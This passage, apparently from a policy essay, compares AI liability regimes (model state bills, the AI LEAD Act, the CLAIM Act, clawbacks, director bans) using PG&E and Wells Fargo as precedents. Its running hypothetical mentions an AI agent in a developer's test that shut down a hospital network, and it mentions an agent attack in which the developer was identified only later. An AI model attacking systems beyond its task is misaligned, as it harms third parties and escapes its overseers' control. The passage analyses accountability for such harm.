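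At a congressional panel in October 2026, speakers discussed copying for AI the Price-Anderson Act, the 1957 law that caps liability for nuclear accidents, as Keith (2026) reported in *Panel*. Under the act, each American reactor operator buys private insurance, and if an accident costs more than the insurance covers, all the operators contribute up to a limit. A similar shared fund would give AI developers a reason to watch one another's safety. Weil objects to the cap because it would remove the incentive to prevent the worst disasters, although he admits that the legal system might not survive some of them.

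The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026) is a model bill that would bring strict liability to American states. The institute campaigns against extreme risks from technology. Its summary, *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), limits the rule to models trained with more than 10^26 operations and to harm that reaches at least one of these levels, in a single event or over 12 months:

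- 100 deaths
- 500 serious injuries
- $1 billion in property damage
- significant disruption of critical infrastructure

The hospital group falls far short of the first three, so its claim would depend on whether losing its network counted as "significant disruption". A developer that published a model's weights would remain strictly liable for five years for foreseeable catastrophic harm caused by modified versions. The summary doesn't mention compulsory insurance or punitive damages, so the bill seems to do little about harm that exceeds a company's assets.

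### Product liability

Other bills would treat an AI system as a product. Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act in September 2025, and PolicySoup's *AI LEAD Act* listed it as still in committee in June 2026. The U.S. Senate's *AI LEAD Act* would let victims sue over careless design, inadequate warnings, a broken promise about the product, or an unreasonably dangerous defect. The developer would be liable for such a defect even if it had taken "all possible care".

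A claimant alleging defective design would normally have to show that a reasonable alternative would have reduced the danger. This could be hard for a hospital that has never examined the agent's inner workings. The bill helps by letting a court infer a defect from the kind of accident that defects ordinarily cause. A hospital shutdown could support that inference, because a properly working agent does not normally cause one.

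But the bill's tests for the defect and the alternative design both apply "at the time of sale or distribution". The developer had neither sold nor distributed its agent, so the hospital might have to rely on ordinary state negligence law, which the bill mostly leaves in place. The bill would also let victims sue a system's deployer if its developer was insolvent, but that would not help here because the developer was running the agent itself.

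Unlike a new criminal law, the Act could apply to harm that happened before Congress passed it. Mondaq's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards For AI Systems* warns that this raises questions of fairness.

Representative Lori Trahan released a draft of another bill, the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act, on 7 October 2026. The bill would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers, according to *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026). The hospital group is a third party because it was never the developer's customer.

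The Future of Life Institute's *Frontier AI Product Liability Act*, a second model bill, may reach individuals as well. Its definition of a developer includes any person who controls a developer through "day-to-day managerial authority" over training, testing or release, but excludes passive investors and board members without that authority. A chief executive who manages this work day to day could therefore be personally liable for damages, though a plaintiff might have to persuade the court that the definition was meant to cover executives as well as parent companies.

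The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026) takes the opposite approach. As introduced in February 2026, the bill would protect a developer from liability for critical harms if it had published a safety protocol and a transparency report and had not caused the harms intentionally or recklessly. If the hospital's losses counted as critical harm, a developer that met the publication requirements and had been grossly negligent but not reckless would pay nothing.

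### The hospital case under each rule

| Rule | Who pays | What the prosecution or victim must prove | Who holds the evidence | What the company's leaders personally lose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slabe's offence | The company, as a fine | The agent caused enough harm, and the company developed and used it | The company, which needs it to prove its precautions | Part of the value of their shares |
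| Diamantis's rule | The company, as a fine | The agent's conduct and apparent intention amount to a crime; the company controlled it and benefited | The company, in the agent's logs | Part of the value of their shares |
| Weil's strict liability | The company and its insurer | The agent caused the losses; for punitive damages, how much worse it could have been | The hospital for its losses; the company for the rest | Part of the value of their shares, and far more with punitive damages |
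| Model strict liability bill | The company | The agent caused the losses, and they count as catastrophic | The hospital for its losses; the company for the rest | Part of the value of their shares |
| AI LEAD Act | The company, if the Act covers internal tests | Careless or defective design caused the losses | Mostly the company | Part of the value of their shares |
| Personal criminal liability | Nobody, unless the court orders the defendant to compensate victims | A named person's gross negligence caused the deaths, beyond reasonable doubt | The company, and the defendant's own messages | Liberty and career, but only for those convicted |

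The hospital could recover damages most easily under strict liability, if the harm was large enough to qualify, but it would still need to know whose agent had attacked it. Hugging Face could not identify its attacker in July until OpenAI came forward, and a developer that expected to owe $10 billion might be less willing to do so.

*Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier et al., 2025) argues that secrecy at AI laboratories makes liability hard to establish, and proposes more thorough safety documentation. The institute's product liability bill offers a practical way to enforce this. Developers would have to keep test results, logs and incident reports for at least six years, and a court could assume that any records they failed to produce were unfavorable to them. The six years run from a model's deployment or release, so legislators should specify that an internal test also starts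 the period.

How much leaders would lose depends on the size of the payment and their stake in the company. If a chief executive owns 2% of the company, an $80 million payment costs her $1.6 million and a $10 billion payment costs her $200 million. Losing $200 million might change her decision about Monday's alert, but losing $1.6 million probably would not. A leader without shares would lose nothing directly. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told senators in 2023 that he had no equity in the company.

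### What happened with PG&E

The Californian power company PG&E has faced nearly every legal consequence a company can face. In November 2018 a worn hook on one of its transmission lines broke and started the Camp Fire, which killed 85 people. California courts already made power companies pay for property their equipment burned, even if the companies had not been negligent.

PG&E filed for bankruptcy two months later, facing claims of more than $30 billion from this and earlier fires. Strict liability had not prevented the fire, and it has not fully compensated the victims. The trust PG&E set up for them, funded partly with its own shares, has paid only about 70% of their approved losses.

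In June 2020 the company pleaded guilty to 84 counts of involuntary manslaughter, and the court fined it about $3.5 million. The chief executive, Bill Johnson, said "guilty" 84 times as the judge read out the names of the dead. No civil settlement provides that kind of public condemnation. But Johnson had joined the company after the fire, the previous chief executive had already left, and prosecutors charged no individuals.

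PG&E was also on probation at the time, after a jury convicted it of safety offences in connection with a gas explosion that killed eight people in 2010. A federal judge supervised it for five years and appointed a monitor. When the probation ended in January 2022, the judge concluded that the attempt to rehabilitate the company had failed.

The PG&E case is only one example, and an AI developer might be easier to reform. A judge can order a developer to stop a test immediately, whereas PG&E had thousands of miles of old power lines to repair and could not switch them all off. Frontier developers also face competition, so they may find it harder than a monopoly would to pass the cost of an accident on to customers. But the case gives little support for the idea that supervising a convicted company can replace holding its managers responsible.

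### Taking back pay and banning directors

Defenders of company liability can answer that the law can penalize executives without sending them to prison. One way is clawback, which requires an executive to return pay she has already received. Since 2015, British banking rules have let banks reclaim bonuses for at least seven years if, for example, there was a serious failure of risk management. American stock exchanges also require listed companies to recover some executive pay, but only after the companies correct their accounts, so an unsafe AI test would not trigger recovery.

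Another option is to ban executives from running companies. After a rogue trader destroyed Barings Bank in 1995, an English court disqualified three former executives who had not taken part in his fraud but had failed to supervise him or the business properly. These bans can last up to 15 years in Britain. American regulators can seek similar bans for securities fraud, but they have no general power to ban an executive for running a dangerous AI test.

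Both penalties can apply to people who have already left the company. John Stumpf retired as chief executive of Wells Fargo in 2016, after the bank admitted that staff had opened accounts without customers' permission. The board took back about $69 million of his pay. In 2020 he settled with the regulator, agreeing to a lifetime ban from banking and a $17.5 million penalty.

Clawback also works when the company is bankrupt, because the money comes from the executive. But like prison, it deters skipped tests better than rare disasters. Suppose again that a chief executive could halve a 1% risk of catastrophe by delaying a launch for a month, and that after a catastrophe she would have to return $250 million in pay. The delay would reduce her expected loss by:

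0.005 × $250 million = $1.25 million

If launching early would add $100 million to the value of her shares, she would not wait. But suppose she also had to return the money if caught skipping a required test, and inspectors caught half of those who skipped it. Her expected loss from skipping the test would be $125 million, so running it would be worthwhile even without the threat of prison.

A founder who controls most of a company's votes could stop the board from reclaiming her pay, so the law would have to let a regulator or court order repayment. Much of her wealth might also be in shares she has owned since founding the company, which ordinary clawback rules do not cover.

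Pay clawbacks and bans are personal penalties, so anyone who relies on them accepts that liability should extend beyond the company. They avoid the cost of a criminal trial and require less proof, and they would probably frighten engineers less if they applied only to senior executives. However, they carry less condemnation than a conviction, and a ban would have little effect on a wealthy founder who was about to retire.
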